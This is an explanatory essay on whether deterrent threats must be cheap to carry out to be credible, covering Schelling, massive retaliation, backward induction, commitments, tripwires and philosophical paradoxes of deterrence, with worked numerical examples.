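# Must a Deterrent Threat Be Cheap to Carry Out to Be Credible?

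## Deterrent threats and why they may not be believed

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect the act to fail or to do them more harm than good. A guard dog can deter a burglar, and a nuclear arsenal can deter a government. Between states, deterrence usually takes the form of a threat, in which one state (the threatener) tells another (the target) that it will do something harmful if the target takes a particular step. If the threat works, the threatener never has to carry it out. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that a theory of deterrence would be a theory of the skilful "nonuse" of military forces.

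Even though nobody expects a deterrent threat to be carried out, it matters how much doing so would hurt the threatener, because the target has to guess whether the threatener would go through with it. A threat that would ruin the state carrying it out looks a lot like a bluff. But if punishing the target would barely hurt the threatener, the target may expect punishment whatever it does, and then it has little reason to comply.

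Deterrence can work by denial, which makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which threatens harm in return. John Foster Dulles (1954), then US Secretary of State, gave a household example of both in his speech *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*. People lock their doors, which is denial, but they don't post an armed guard in every home, because they rely mainly on a community that can punish anyone who breaks in. The military equivalents are an army strong enough to stop an invasion at the border and bombers that would wreck the invader's cities afterwards.

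A threat of punishment deters a target only if the target believes it. An explainer by the US think tank Defense Priorities (2025) gives the usual account, which is that the target must perceive both the capability and the will to carry out the threat. Dulles said much the same to a California business audience, in a speech excerpted by Time magazine, and added that power and will are useless without each other. Credibility can be defined as the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target does the forbidden act. Because this depends on the target's beliefs, a threatener can be entirely sincere and still have very little credibility.

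A threat's potency, as distinct from its credibility, is how much harm or loss the threatened action would cause the target. A parking fine of a few pence is credible but deters nobody. Prison for overtime parking, an example of Schelling's, is a potent threat but hard to believe. He argued that a threat is too large only when its size makes people stop believing it, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out.

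The target also needs assurance, meaning confidence that it will escape punishment if it complies. An employer who is going to sack everyone on Friday can't make people punctual by threatening to sack them. Schelling argued that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implicit promise that the target will survive if it complies.

Schelling preferred to keep the word "threat" for something the threatener would rather not do. In his sense, telling a trespasser that you'll shoot is a threat, but telling him that you'll call the police is only a "warning", since you would want to call them anyway. Ordinary usage and most writing on deterrence call both of these threats, but the difference between them is how much the speaker would lose by following through.

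### Three costs that are easy to confuse

When someone calls a threat cheap, they might mean any of three things.

People who call a threat cheap might mean that it is cheap to make. Signalling cost is what a state pays to issue a threat or prepare to carry it out, including the cost of speeches, exercises, and missiles in silos. The state pays this whether or not the target misbehaves.

People who call a threat "cheap" might mean that the threatener would lose little by carrying it out. That loss is the threat's execution cost. Or they might mean that the threat wouldn't hurt the target much, which describes its potency and is separate from its execution cost.

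A lawsuit shows the difference between the cost of making a threat, the cost of carrying it out, and the harm to the target. The letter threatening to sue costs little, the suit may cost a fortune, and the defendant may owe less in damages than the plaintiff spends on legal fees. Schelling used the threat of an expensive suit for small damages to show that a threatened act need not hurt the target more than the threatener. He also gave the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. Both threats can work if the other side believes them.

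Schelling returned to the point in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Pedestrians who walk against the lights on a busy street deter trucks by stepping in front of them, although the pedestrians would come off worse in a collision. His military case is Hungary in 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising and the West stayed out. On Schelling's reading, Western governments held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, not because they thought a war would hurt them more than it would hurt the Soviet bloc. Comparing the damage on each side therefore doesn't settle whether a threat will deter. But if carrying out a threat would badly hurt the side making it, the target may doubt the threat.

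Execution cost itself has several parts, and they behave quite differently.

*Resources* are the simplest part, and include munitions, aircraft, crews and money. The resources needed for a single air raid may be trivial next to a defence budget, but those needed for a long ground war are enormous.

*Retaliation and escalation* are the risks that the target hits back or that a small fight grows into a large one. With nuclear threats, these risks far outweigh the other drawbacks of carrying out the threat. They may be very small for a conventional strike on a weak state but could be large for the same strike on a nuclear-armed state.

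*Political and legal damage* is what the threatener loses with its own voters, its allies and the courts. Schelling noted that tanks may threaten too much to convince rioters, who can guess that the crew won't want to fire the machine guns. His remedy was an electric bumper with a shock so mild that people would expect the crew to leave it switched on. Similarly, a government that receives foreign aid may not believe a threat to end it altogether, because doing so would plainly hurt both governments.

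Carrying out a threat can also mean *loss of a capability*, the consequence people most often forget. Some weapons work only while the target doesn't know about them, such as a spy's access to a building or an undiscovered flaw in the target's software. Once the threatener uses such a weapon, the target can find the hole and close it, so the threatener gives up every future use. Nuclear missiles mostly avoid this problem because they work just as well on an enemy who knows they exist. Secrecy also makes it harder to threaten believably, since a threatener who describes a secret weapon in enough detail to convince the target may lose it without ever using it.

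Carrying out a threat can also bring the threatener gains. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying has to hire lawyers, but also gets the flat back. Net execution cost is execution cost minus such gains, and it can be negative. A state that destroys a rival's weapons factory as punishment also leaves the rival with fewer weapons, so it might have wanted to destroy the factory anyway.

### Massive retaliation

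The best-known threat that was cheap to prepare but ruinous to carry out is the policy, soon called massive retaliation, that Dulles announced in New York on 12 January 1954. The Korean War had ended in an armistice six months earlier, and the Eisenhower administration did not want to fight another like it. Dulles argued that meeting each Communist attack locally with similar forces would be too expensive, because the United States would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air. American security spending had already passed $50 billion a year, with projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. Dulles did not give up local defence, but he wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost". He proposed to rely mainly on the capacity to "retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing", which meant chiefly the atomic bomb.

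The political scientist Hans Morgenthau answered two months later in *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954). He counted fifteen references to comparative cost in a speech of about 3,500 words, and reminded the "money savers" that even a Korean War fought forever would be cheaper than an atomic war. Dulles was considering the cost of being ready for war, and bombers were indeed cheaper than dozens of army divisions, but Morgenthau was considering the cost of carrying out the threat.

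Carrying out an atomic threat was becoming more dangerous for the United States. Morgenthau accepted that in the 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the near-certainty of an atomic war may have kept the Soviet Union behind the lines of 1945. But he thought atomic retaliation was a sure deterrent only for a state with a monopoly, or at least a vast superiority, in the weapon. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 and might be able to "retaliate against the retaliation".

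A Soviet ally might consider seizing a small territory in Asia even though the United States has announced that it might answer with atomic weapons. Once the territory has fallen, bombing Soviet cities would not obviously recover it, and could bring Soviet bombs down on the United States or its allies. Soviet leaders therefore have reason to doubt that an American president would do it. Schelling used massive retaliation against small encroachments as a typical example of the hard kind of threat, one that the threatener has no incentive to carry out either before the event or after it.

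Morgenthau drew a different conclusion. Before 1954, he wrote, the United States could respond to a local attack by doing nothing, resisting on the spot, or striking at the source with atomic bombs. Cutting conventional forces reduced its ability to resist on the spot, and he worried that this would make Washington more tempted to use the bomb. A sceptic about the threat's credibility would instead expect Washington to do nothing. Both readings are reasonable, but the sceptic's is more plausible the more damage the Soviet Union could do in return.

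The record of the time doesn't settle the question. Dulles credited the Korean armistice partly to the enemy's fear that the war might spread, but wars end for many reasons. In the same speech he warned of "grave consequences" if the Chinese army openly attacked in Indochina, where France was fighting the Communist-led Viet Minh. That May the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu fell, and no atomic retaliation followed. The Viet Minh had Chinese help but no invading Chinese army, so strictly speaking China had not crossed Dulles's line. Still, the French defeat shows how much an opponent could achieve without crossing it. By 1957 Dulles was writing that the West might come to rely less on vast retaliatory power and more on forces that could resist a Soviet attack short of all-out war.

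A threat's credibility depends on how much the defender has at stake, as well as on the harm it would suffer by carrying the threat out. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The army and the missiles were the same in both cases. Defense Priorities describes this as a problem with any promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons, because the protector has to risk annihilation on someone else's behalf. Governments have tried to reduce the problem with commitments, which are steps they take beforehand to remove or penalise the option of backing down.

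### A running example in numbers

A small example with made-up numbers makes these relationships easier to see. The units could be money, territory or anything else that both states care about.

- The target gains G = 10 if it violates, meaning that it does the forbidden act.
- The threatened action would harm the target by H = 40.
- Carrying out the threat costs the threatener c and brings it a gain of b, so its net execution cost is c − b.
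- The target thinks the threatener will follow through with probability p. This is the threat's credibility.

If the target complies, it gains nothing and loses nothing. If it violates, it collects G for certain and suffers H with probability p, so on average it ends up with G − pH. Violating is a losing bet when that figure is below zero, and the threat therefore deters the target when

pH > G.

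Here that means 40p > 10, or p > 0.25. A 25% chance of punishment is the break-even point.

| Credibility (p) | Expected harm (pH) | Average result of violating (G − pH) | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | +6 | Violates |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | Could go either way |
| 50% | 20 | −10 | Complies |
| 100% | 40 | −30 | Complies |

A threat can deter even when the target thinks punishment is unlikely. In this example, it still deters a target who believes there is a two-in-three chance that the threat is a bluff.

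The condition assumes that the violation succeeds. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a more general version, which multiplies the target's gain by the chance that the act works. Denial lowers that chance. If the defences the target must breach cut it to one half, the expected gain falls to 5, and a 12.5% chance of punishment is enough to break even. The condition also assumes perfect assurance, meaning that a target that complies suffers no harm. Finally, it assumes that the target makes this kind of calculation. Schelling acknowledged that conclusions based on rational behaviour might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature of it.

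Still, the inequality shows both the sense and the weakness of massive retaliation. Raising H from 40 to 4,000 lowers the break-even point to a quarter of one per cent, so an enormous threat can deter a target that thinks it almost certainly empty. But making a threat a hundred times more harmful doesn't help if it becomes several hundred times less believable. If carrying it out would be so terrible for both sides that the target puts the chance at one in a thousand, the expected harm is 4, against a gain of 10, and the target goes ahead.

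Neither c nor b appears in the condition, so the target has no reason to care how much carrying out the punishment would hurt the threatener, except as a clue to p. It is hard to tell how good a clue it is. The question now arises for AI projects because some strategists expect states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Some of that sabotage might do little harm to the state that carries it out. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on US-China competition from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that cyberattacks on a leading state's most advanced AI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026).

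## The argument that a threat is believed only if carrying it out pays

One argument holds that a threat is credible only if the threatener would still want to carry it out after a violation. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a neighbour if the neighbour seizes an island, and the neighbour seizes it anyway. The threat has failed to protect the island, so the government must now decide whether bombing would do it any good. If bombing would only add to its losses, a sensible government won't do it, and a neighbour that can foresee this has no reason to fear the threat.

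Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The target looks ahead and works out what the threatener would do after a violation.
2. The threatener decides afresh at that point, whatever it said before.
3. It then carries out the threat only if doing so leaves it better off than doing nothing.
4. So the target won't believe a threat whose net execution cost is above zero.

If this is right, hardly anything Schelling would have called a threat can work, though what he called warnings still can.

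### Working backwards through the example

In the running example, the target gains 10 by violating and would lose 40 if punished. Suppose the threatener loses 20 from the violation, and that punishing the target would lose it another 15 but gain it 5. The net execution cost is then 10.

| What happens | Target ends up with | Threatener ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 0 |
| Target violates, threatener does nothing | +10 | −20 |
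| Target violates, threatener punishes | −30 | −30 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then moving back to the start. Here the threatener decides last. After a violation, it gets −20 if it does nothing and −30 if it punishes, so it does nothing. The target can predict this, so it compares +10 for violating with 0 for complying, and violates.

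The size of the punishment doesn't matter. The target would violate even if it stood to lose 4,000 instead of 40, because it doesn't expect to be punished. The damage done by the violation doesn't matter either. If the threatener lost 200 instead of 20, it would be no more likely to punish, since it has lost that amount whether it punishes or not. A heavy loss gives the threatener a reason to punish only if punishing undoes some of the harm or prevents more of it. If punishing brought in 25 instead of 5, perhaps by recovering part of what the target took, the threatener would end up with −10 if it punished and −20 if it didn't, so it would punish. The target would then end up with −30 if it violated, so it would comply.

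In the version where punishing loses the threatener 10, the threatener could still plan to punish defiance, and the target could comply because it expects punishment. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own plan. The target would drop from 0 to −30 by defying the threat, and the threatener would gain nothing by giving up a plan it never has to carry out. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and it can include a bluff as long as nobody tests it.

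In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection. It requires each player's plan to be the best available from every decision point onwards, including points that nobody expects to reach. The plan to punish fails this test at the point just after a violation, so the standard rules out the equilibrium that depends on it.

### Perfect deterrence theory

In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), the political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour built a theory of deterrence in which a threat is credible when the player who makes it would prefer to carry it out. They thought most Cold War strategists had got credibility wrong by relying on the game of Chicken.

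Chicken is named after a contest in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the version for states, each state either respects the status quo or tries to overturn it. Each likes winning best, then the status quo, then giving way, and likes a clash least. Once one state has tried to overturn the status quo, the other does better by giving way than by clashing. Zagare and Kilgour therefore object that anyone who models nuclear deterrence as Chicken has assumed from the start that no rational leader would ever choose to resist aggression. Yet the strategists who used this model also expected the prospect of resistance to deter aggression.

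Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, makes the same complaint about Schelling, who wrote that it doesn't always help "to be, or to be believed to be, fully rational". Zagare takes this to mean that it is rational to be irrational. He thinks a theory is inconsistent if it requires a rational aggressor and a defender who retaliates irrationally, and that an inconsistent theory can be used to justify any policy.

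In perfect deterrence theory, some states would rather fight than give way and others wouldn't, and the target of a threat may not know which kind it is dealing with. Zagare and Kilgour intend the theory to cover states with or without nuclear weapons, and even quarrels between individuals.

This gets rid of the inconsistency, but it makes nuclear deterrence look rather fragile. Two states might both prefer to give way rather than fight a nuclear war. Chicken would then accurately describe their situation, and neither could deter the other by threatening such a war if each knew the other's preferences. Anyone who accepts the argument and also believes that nuclear threats worked in the Cold War has to say that some leaders would have preferred to retaliate, or that their rivals couldn't rule it out.

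### Expensive threats can be believable

The argument concerns net cost, although people sometimes state it loosely, as though an expensive threat could never be credible. A government that sends an army to retake an occupied province may spend a hundred times what an air raid would cost and still be glad it did. By this argument, a threatened response that costs 100 and brings in 120 is credible, while one that costs 2 and brings in nothing is not. This helps to explain why nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, since the fighting would be terrible but the United States would be fighting to keep the state.

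A threat also doesn't have to hurt the target more than the threatener, as Schelling's examples of pedestrians and lawsuits suggested. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev shows this at the end of a lecture on credible commitments, *National Security Strategy* (2014), using a very simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States can either attack Cuba or blockade it. If it attacks, the Soviet Union fights or backs down. If it blockades, Soviet ships turn back or try to break through, and if they try, the United States has to fight or give in.

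| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| US attacks, Soviets back down | 5 | −15 |
| US blockades, Soviet ships turn back | 2 | −2 |
| US blockades, Soviets break through, US gives in | −15 | 5 |
| War | −10 | −5 |

War is twice as bad for the United States, with a payoff of −10, as for the Soviet Union, with a payoff of −5. The outcome can be found by reasoning backwards from the last choice. If Soviet ships challenged the blockade, the United States would fight, because it prefers −10 to −15. The Soviet Union would therefore turn back, because it prefers −2 to −5. An American attack would lead to war, because the Soviet Union prefers −5 to −15, so the United States chooses the blockade and gets 2. Slantchev finds the same result when war has a payoff of −10 for both sides.

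The Soviet Union compares what it would lose in a war with what it would lose by turning back. American losses affect only what the United States would do. If the United States stood to lose 20 in a war, it would rather give in, and the Soviet ships could sail on. The threat would also fail if the Soviet Union stood to lose only 1 in a war, because that is less than it would lose by turning back.

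A war that leaves the United States 10 worse off can still pass a test that requires a net gain, because the alternative at the point of decision is giving in, which leaves it 15 worse off. Fighting is therefore 5 better than giving in, though 12 worse than if the Soviet ships had turned back.

### When the target has to guess

The argument so far assumes that the target knows exactly what the threatener would lose by punishing. Governments rarely know this about each other, so a threat's credibility becomes a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. This probability, p, is the target's estimate of how likely it is that the threatener's gain b from punishing is larger than its loss c, since the threatener still punishes only in that case.

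Suppose the target knows that b is 5 but thinks that c could be anything from 0 to 50, with every value equally likely. Then c is below 5 in one case out of ten, so p is 10%. With a punishment of 40, the expected harm is 4, which is less than the gain of 10, so the target violates. If the punishment were 400 and the target's beliefs about c stayed the same, the expected harm would be 40, and the target would comply even though it thought the threat was probably a bluff.

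But beliefs about c probably wouldn't stay the same. A more harmful punishment usually costs more to carry out, if only because the target will hit back harder. If the punishment grows a hundredfold to 4,000 and the highest possible cost rises with it to 5,000, the chance that c is below 5 falls to one in a thousand, and the expected harm is back to 4.

The result changes if the target is also unsure what sort of person it is dealing with. Perhaps it sees a 1% chance that the other side's leader is vengeful enough to retaliate at any price. With a punishment of 40, that adds only 0.4 to the expected harm. With a punishment of 4,000 it adds 40, which is enough to deter on its own. This seems to be the most plausible way for a doubtful threat of enormous harm to work, and the leader doesn't actually have to be vengeful. (Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance gets to a probability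 by another route, because there nobody has to choose the disaster.)

### Tying one's own hands

The argument assumes that the threatener makes a new decision after the violation. States have worked hard to remove that choice. The classic example is an army that burns the bridges behind it so that it can't retreat.

Slantchev uses a small game to show how a side in a crisis can gain by removing one of its own options. Two sides can each escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if neither does, nothing changes. When neither side knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each escalates a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 on average. But if one side visibly removes its own option of holding back before the crisis begins, the other will lose 5 if it escalates and only 1 if it holds back. It therefore holds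 back, and the committed side gains 1.

Most real commitments are weaker than this. They let the threatener back down but attach a penalty to doing so. In the running example, where punishing leaves the threatener 10 worse off overall, any penalty above 10 is enough to make the threatener punish. The backward reasoning still applies, but with different payoffs. The practical difficulty is creating a large enough penalty and making sure the target knows about it.

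A state can try to take the decision to retaliate away from people. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on Soviet territory, but it hasn't told the Americans, so the device deters nobody. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. Slantchev points out that a system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, like a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere. American planners faced the same problem with the nuclear bombers they kept in the air during the Cold War. They ended up telling crews to fly to a holding point and go home unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made an accidental war less likely, but it gave the decision back to a person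 who might decide not to attack.

Delegation gives the decision to someone who would find the threat easier to carry out. France considered leaving control of its nuclear weapons to the military, and some serious proposals would have given West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons, on the theory that Germans would be readier than Americans to use them against an invading Soviet army. But the target has to believe that the delegation is real, and a leader used to totalitarian rule may not believe that Congress can bind a president. Delegating to a general who is readier to use nuclear weapons may also make their use in the wrong circumstances more likely.

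When reputation is at stake, the penalty for backing down comes later. If the United States gave up West Berlin, other rivals might test it elsewhere, and those future losses could be worse than the losses from fighting now. Slantchev says this requires that the threatener care enough about the future, that it expect to keep dealing with the same audience for a long time, and that people draw conclusions from one dispute about another. He thinks all three conditions are hard to meet. They look hardest to meet for the biggest threats, because after an all-out nuclear war there might be no later disputes in which a reputation could be useful.

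Commitments can also go wrong when both sides make them at once, because a commitment can deter only if the other side learns of it before making a similar one. In July 1914 Russia wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany. But its railway schedules didn't let it turn a partial mobilisation into a full one, and a partial one would have left it exposed to a German attack, so it mobilised fully. Germany's own plan called for a surprise attack on neutral Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise, which left almost no time to stop and negotiate. Historians still argue about how much the timetables contributed to the war.

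### Whether tripwires work

The commitment researchers have examined most closely is the tripwire, a force stationed on an ally's territory that is too small to stop an invasion. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin, which had about 12,000 Allied troops, including about 7,000 Americans. He wrote of what they could do against the Red Army, "Bluntly, they can die," and he thought their deaths would make it impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. Slantchev adds that such a force makes it harder to take territory in pieces too small to provoke a response, because the attacker has to arrive in strength and kill Americans.

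Reiter and Poast think the benefits of tripwire forces are exaggerated (*The Truth About Tripwires*, 2021). Soldiers' deaths don't reliably create a demand for war. The United States eventually withdrew after American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. After attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men in October 1941, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. Beirut and Mogadishu are imperfect comparisons because the peacekeepers there weren't guarding a treaty ally against invasion, but these cases make it hard to treat intervention as automatic.

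Reiter and Poast also point out that an attacker might overrun the small force and fortify its position before help arrives. The public back home may be furious, but intervening would now mean heavier losses. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

Even the Berlin garrison may not have been the success it seemed. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, and that Soviet and East German officials didn't discuss an invasion even as a contingency. The garrison therefore had no planned attack to deter. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because officials might never have bothered to discuss an invasion if the garrison made it look hopeless from the start.

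Reiter and Poast's other main evidence is that North Korea held back in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force in the South, and attacked in 1950, when only a small one remained. They conclude that troops deter when there are enough of them to change the local balance of power, which is deterrence by denial. Much else changed between those years, including the Communist victory in China's civil war, so it is hard to say how much the troop reduction mattered.

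Surveys allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. In an experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, which Reiter and Poast describe, respondents who read that 20 Americans died in the first fighting disapproved more strongly of a president who made a threat and then backed down. The most direct test is Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), which asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on troops stationed abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation.

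In 2018 the website Hot Air excerpted an article on whether American forces in South Korea would work as a tripwire. The article reported that respondents were about 3 percentage points more likely to support defending a country if they read that tens of thousands of American troops were there, and that a few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty added about 5 points. As tripwire theory would predict, a small force seems to raise support about as much as a large one, but neither raises it much.

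These surveys asked ordinary Americans about imaginary wars, but credibility depends on what a foreign government expects an American president to do. A president who wants to fight could use even a modest rise in public anger to justify it. Slack, in a University of Chicago dissertation on deployments in Chad, Cyprus, Taiwan and elsewhere, argues that researchers have underestimated the political power of tripwires and that even a small force can constrain the state that sends it. On the present evidence, a tripwire probably increases the penalty for backing down, but a government would be unwise to assume that the increase is enough to make its threat credible.

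### Could a rational state carry out a losing threat?

The remaining assumption is that the threatener will carry out the threat only if it benefits from doing so. People don't always behave this way. Reiter and Poast cite a survey about an imaginary Iranian attack on American forces, in which the desire for revenge was a key reason respondents supported a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians. Richard Nixon tried to benefit from looking irrational. He told his adviser Henry Kissinger that it would be good if the Soviets and the North Vietnamese thought he was "out of control", but Slantchev concludes that this didn't work.

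Philosophers have asked whether a fully rational person could carry out a threat when doing so isn't worthwhile. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka set out the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), and later reworked the article for his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky because the enemy has good spies, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

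Kavka concluded that it would be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Normally an intention has important effects only because it leads to an act. But a deterrent intention can do all its good by changing what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

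He then asked whether a rational and morally good person could form such an intention, and decided that they could not. Such a person can pledge to retaliate, but however hard they try, they can't rationally intend to, because a rational intention has to fit one's own view of the reasons for acting, and here those reasons are all against retaliating. Kavka later illustrated this with a puzzle in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone, so by tomorrow you'll have no reason to drink. The puzzle is whether you can really intend to drink it when you know this. If Kavka is right, the case against threats that would harm the threatener to carry out becomes stronger. When a bluff won't work, a rational and good person can't make such a threat sincerely either,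 although a vengeful person can.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In a 1984 article on deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to adopt the intention to punish a violation, it is also rational to act on it, even though punishing leaves the threatener worse off. Suppose that in the running example a sincere threat cuts the chance of a violation from 90% to 10%. Without the threat, the threatener expects to lose 0.9 × 20, or 18. With it, the expected loss is 0.1 × 30, or 3, because a threatener whose threat fails loses 20 from the violation and another 10 from punishing it. Adopting the intention is therefore rational, and on Gauthier's view so is punishing if the threat fails.

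Gauthier's argument is easiest to accept for promises. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) described two farmers who would both do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, he gains nothing by returning the help. If he only ever does what benefits him at the time, his neighbour will realise this and refuse to help him. He would do better if he could give a sincere assurance, and he can do that only if he expects to keep it. So Gauthier thought a rational person should choose the best plan as a whole and then stick to it.

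Threats fit this reasoning less well, as the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein explains in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999). A farmer who keeps his promise has already had help with the harvest and is still glad he made the deal, whereas a threatener whose threat has failed has gained nothing and regrets making it. Gauthier tried to solve this problem in 1994 by arguing that a general policy of carrying out threats could be worthwhile even when carrying out a particular threat wasn't. Finkelstein says he later abandoned this argument because a policy that hasn't yet produced any benefits may never do so. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that his original calculation made sense only if a prior commitment ensured that the threatener would follow through, which brings back the problem of how to make such a commitment.

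Finkelstein tried to rescue part of Gauthier's view by comparing a failed threat to a losing lottery ticket. The threatener did get the better chance of obedience it wanted, so it should carry out the threat if that improvement was worth more than the full loss from doing so. In the example, the threat lowered the chance of a loss of 20 by 80 percentage points, which is worth 16. Carrying it out would lose the threatener 10, so it should go ahead. If carrying it out meant losing 100, Gauthier's 1984 reasoning would still favour making the threat, since that would reduce the expected loss from 18 to 12 (0.1 × 120). But the threat would fail Finkelstein's test, because 16 is less than 100. So even this sympathetic version of Gauthier's argument fails for ruinous threats, where it would be most useful.

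In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) thought Gauthier was wrong to judge the act of retaliating by the intention to retaliate. Lewis saw them as different actions, so he found nothing inconsistent in calling one right and the other wrong. This seems the better view of what is rational. But it doesn't make the threat any less believable, because Lewis also accepted that someone who has really formed the intention might retaliate, and a target has reason to fear retaliation even if it would be irrational.

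Lewis added that the paradox had nothing to do with the actual nuclear policy of the United States. The paradox requires a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless, and he thought no leader could know that. After a large attack, the president would have only a rough idea of what had been destroyed and what was left. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy hadn't fired yet, help to stop the war, or achieve nothing. In the running example, this means the president couldn't be sure that c was larger than b, and the enemy couldn't be sure of it beforehand either.

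Lewis thought that even a counterattack aimed only at unfired missiles would do dreadful damage, and that the enemy couldn't be sure an angry president would stop there. He thought this was plenty to deter anyone. "You don't tangle with tigers," he wrote elsewhere, in a line quoted in Inference's *MAD Made World*. Kavka likewise came to think that simply having the weapons was enough.

That argument is persuasive for a direct nuclear attack on the United States. Lewis thought it probably held even if the United States extended its nuclear threats further than was prudent, but he seems too confident about that. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons over a small piece of an ally's territory hasn't lost any cities yet, and has a fairly good idea of how much damage retaliation could do.

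## Threats that leave the outcome partly to chance

A president who would never choose nuclear war over a small piece of an ally's territory might still send troops there, knowing that the fighting could escalate to nuclear war. Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was that, although a state can't believably threaten to choose a disaster, it can take a step that makes one somewhat more likely and leave the other side to decide whether the danger continues.

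His simplest example has two people in a boat. If one of them says he'll drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But he might well be willing to rock the boat hard enough that it could tip over. He has to rock it, though, because talking about the danger convinces nobody.

In another example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car speeds up, and then he needs a moment to understand and obey. They could crash in that moment, so the driver can't make the threat without taking some risk. The threat also works only if some speeds are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver could only threaten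 suicide, and the hitchhiker would ignore him.

### Why the threatener can't keep full control

Schelling thought it was usually a mistake for a government to seek the same effect by announcing that it *may* retaliate. By saying "may", the government admits that it hasn't committed itself. The target will then ask what the government would prefer to do after a violation, and the backward reasoning described earlier applies in full. If the government then lets a violation pass, it confirms what the target suspected.

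Chance can help only if something outside the threatener's control affects the outcome. Schelling put the threatener's position as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty could come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer's panic, or one side's misreading of the other's intentions. It could also come from the ordinary workings of government. A cabinet's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies the staff have finished, and nobody, including the cabinet, can predict that.

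To find the threat credible, the target therefore needs to believe only that the threatener would take the risky step, which is much easier to believe than that it would choose a nuclear war. This kind of threat can also remain credible after a target defies it. When a target defies an ordinary threat and the threatener does nothing, everyone learns that the threat was a bluff. But if a target provokes a dangerous crisis and no war follows, it has learned very little about the risk, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe.

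Schelling used the word "brinkmanship" for deliberately creating a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. He described the brink as a curved, uneven slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than the cliff edge people tend to picture, where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Neither the person on the slope nor anyone watching knows quite how much more dangerous the next step would be.

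### Limited war in Europe

In 1960 few people were confident that Western troops could stop a determined Soviet invasion of Europe. Schelling thought the main danger of any war between the superpowers, however small, was that it would make all-out war more likely, whether or not anyone chose it. A threat to fight a limited war was therefore a threat of both battlefield losses and a higher risk of all-out war. He thought the usual account of how Western troops might still deter an invasion left out this danger, because it treated escalation as a series of deliberate decisions by each side, leading up to the choice of all-out war.

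On the older view, the troops in Europe were a tripwire that would set off a general war if the Soviet Union attacked them. Schelling instead imagined a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war would rise with each one the invader crossed. On this view, even an army that expects to lose can deter an invader, because general war might break out before the invader wins.

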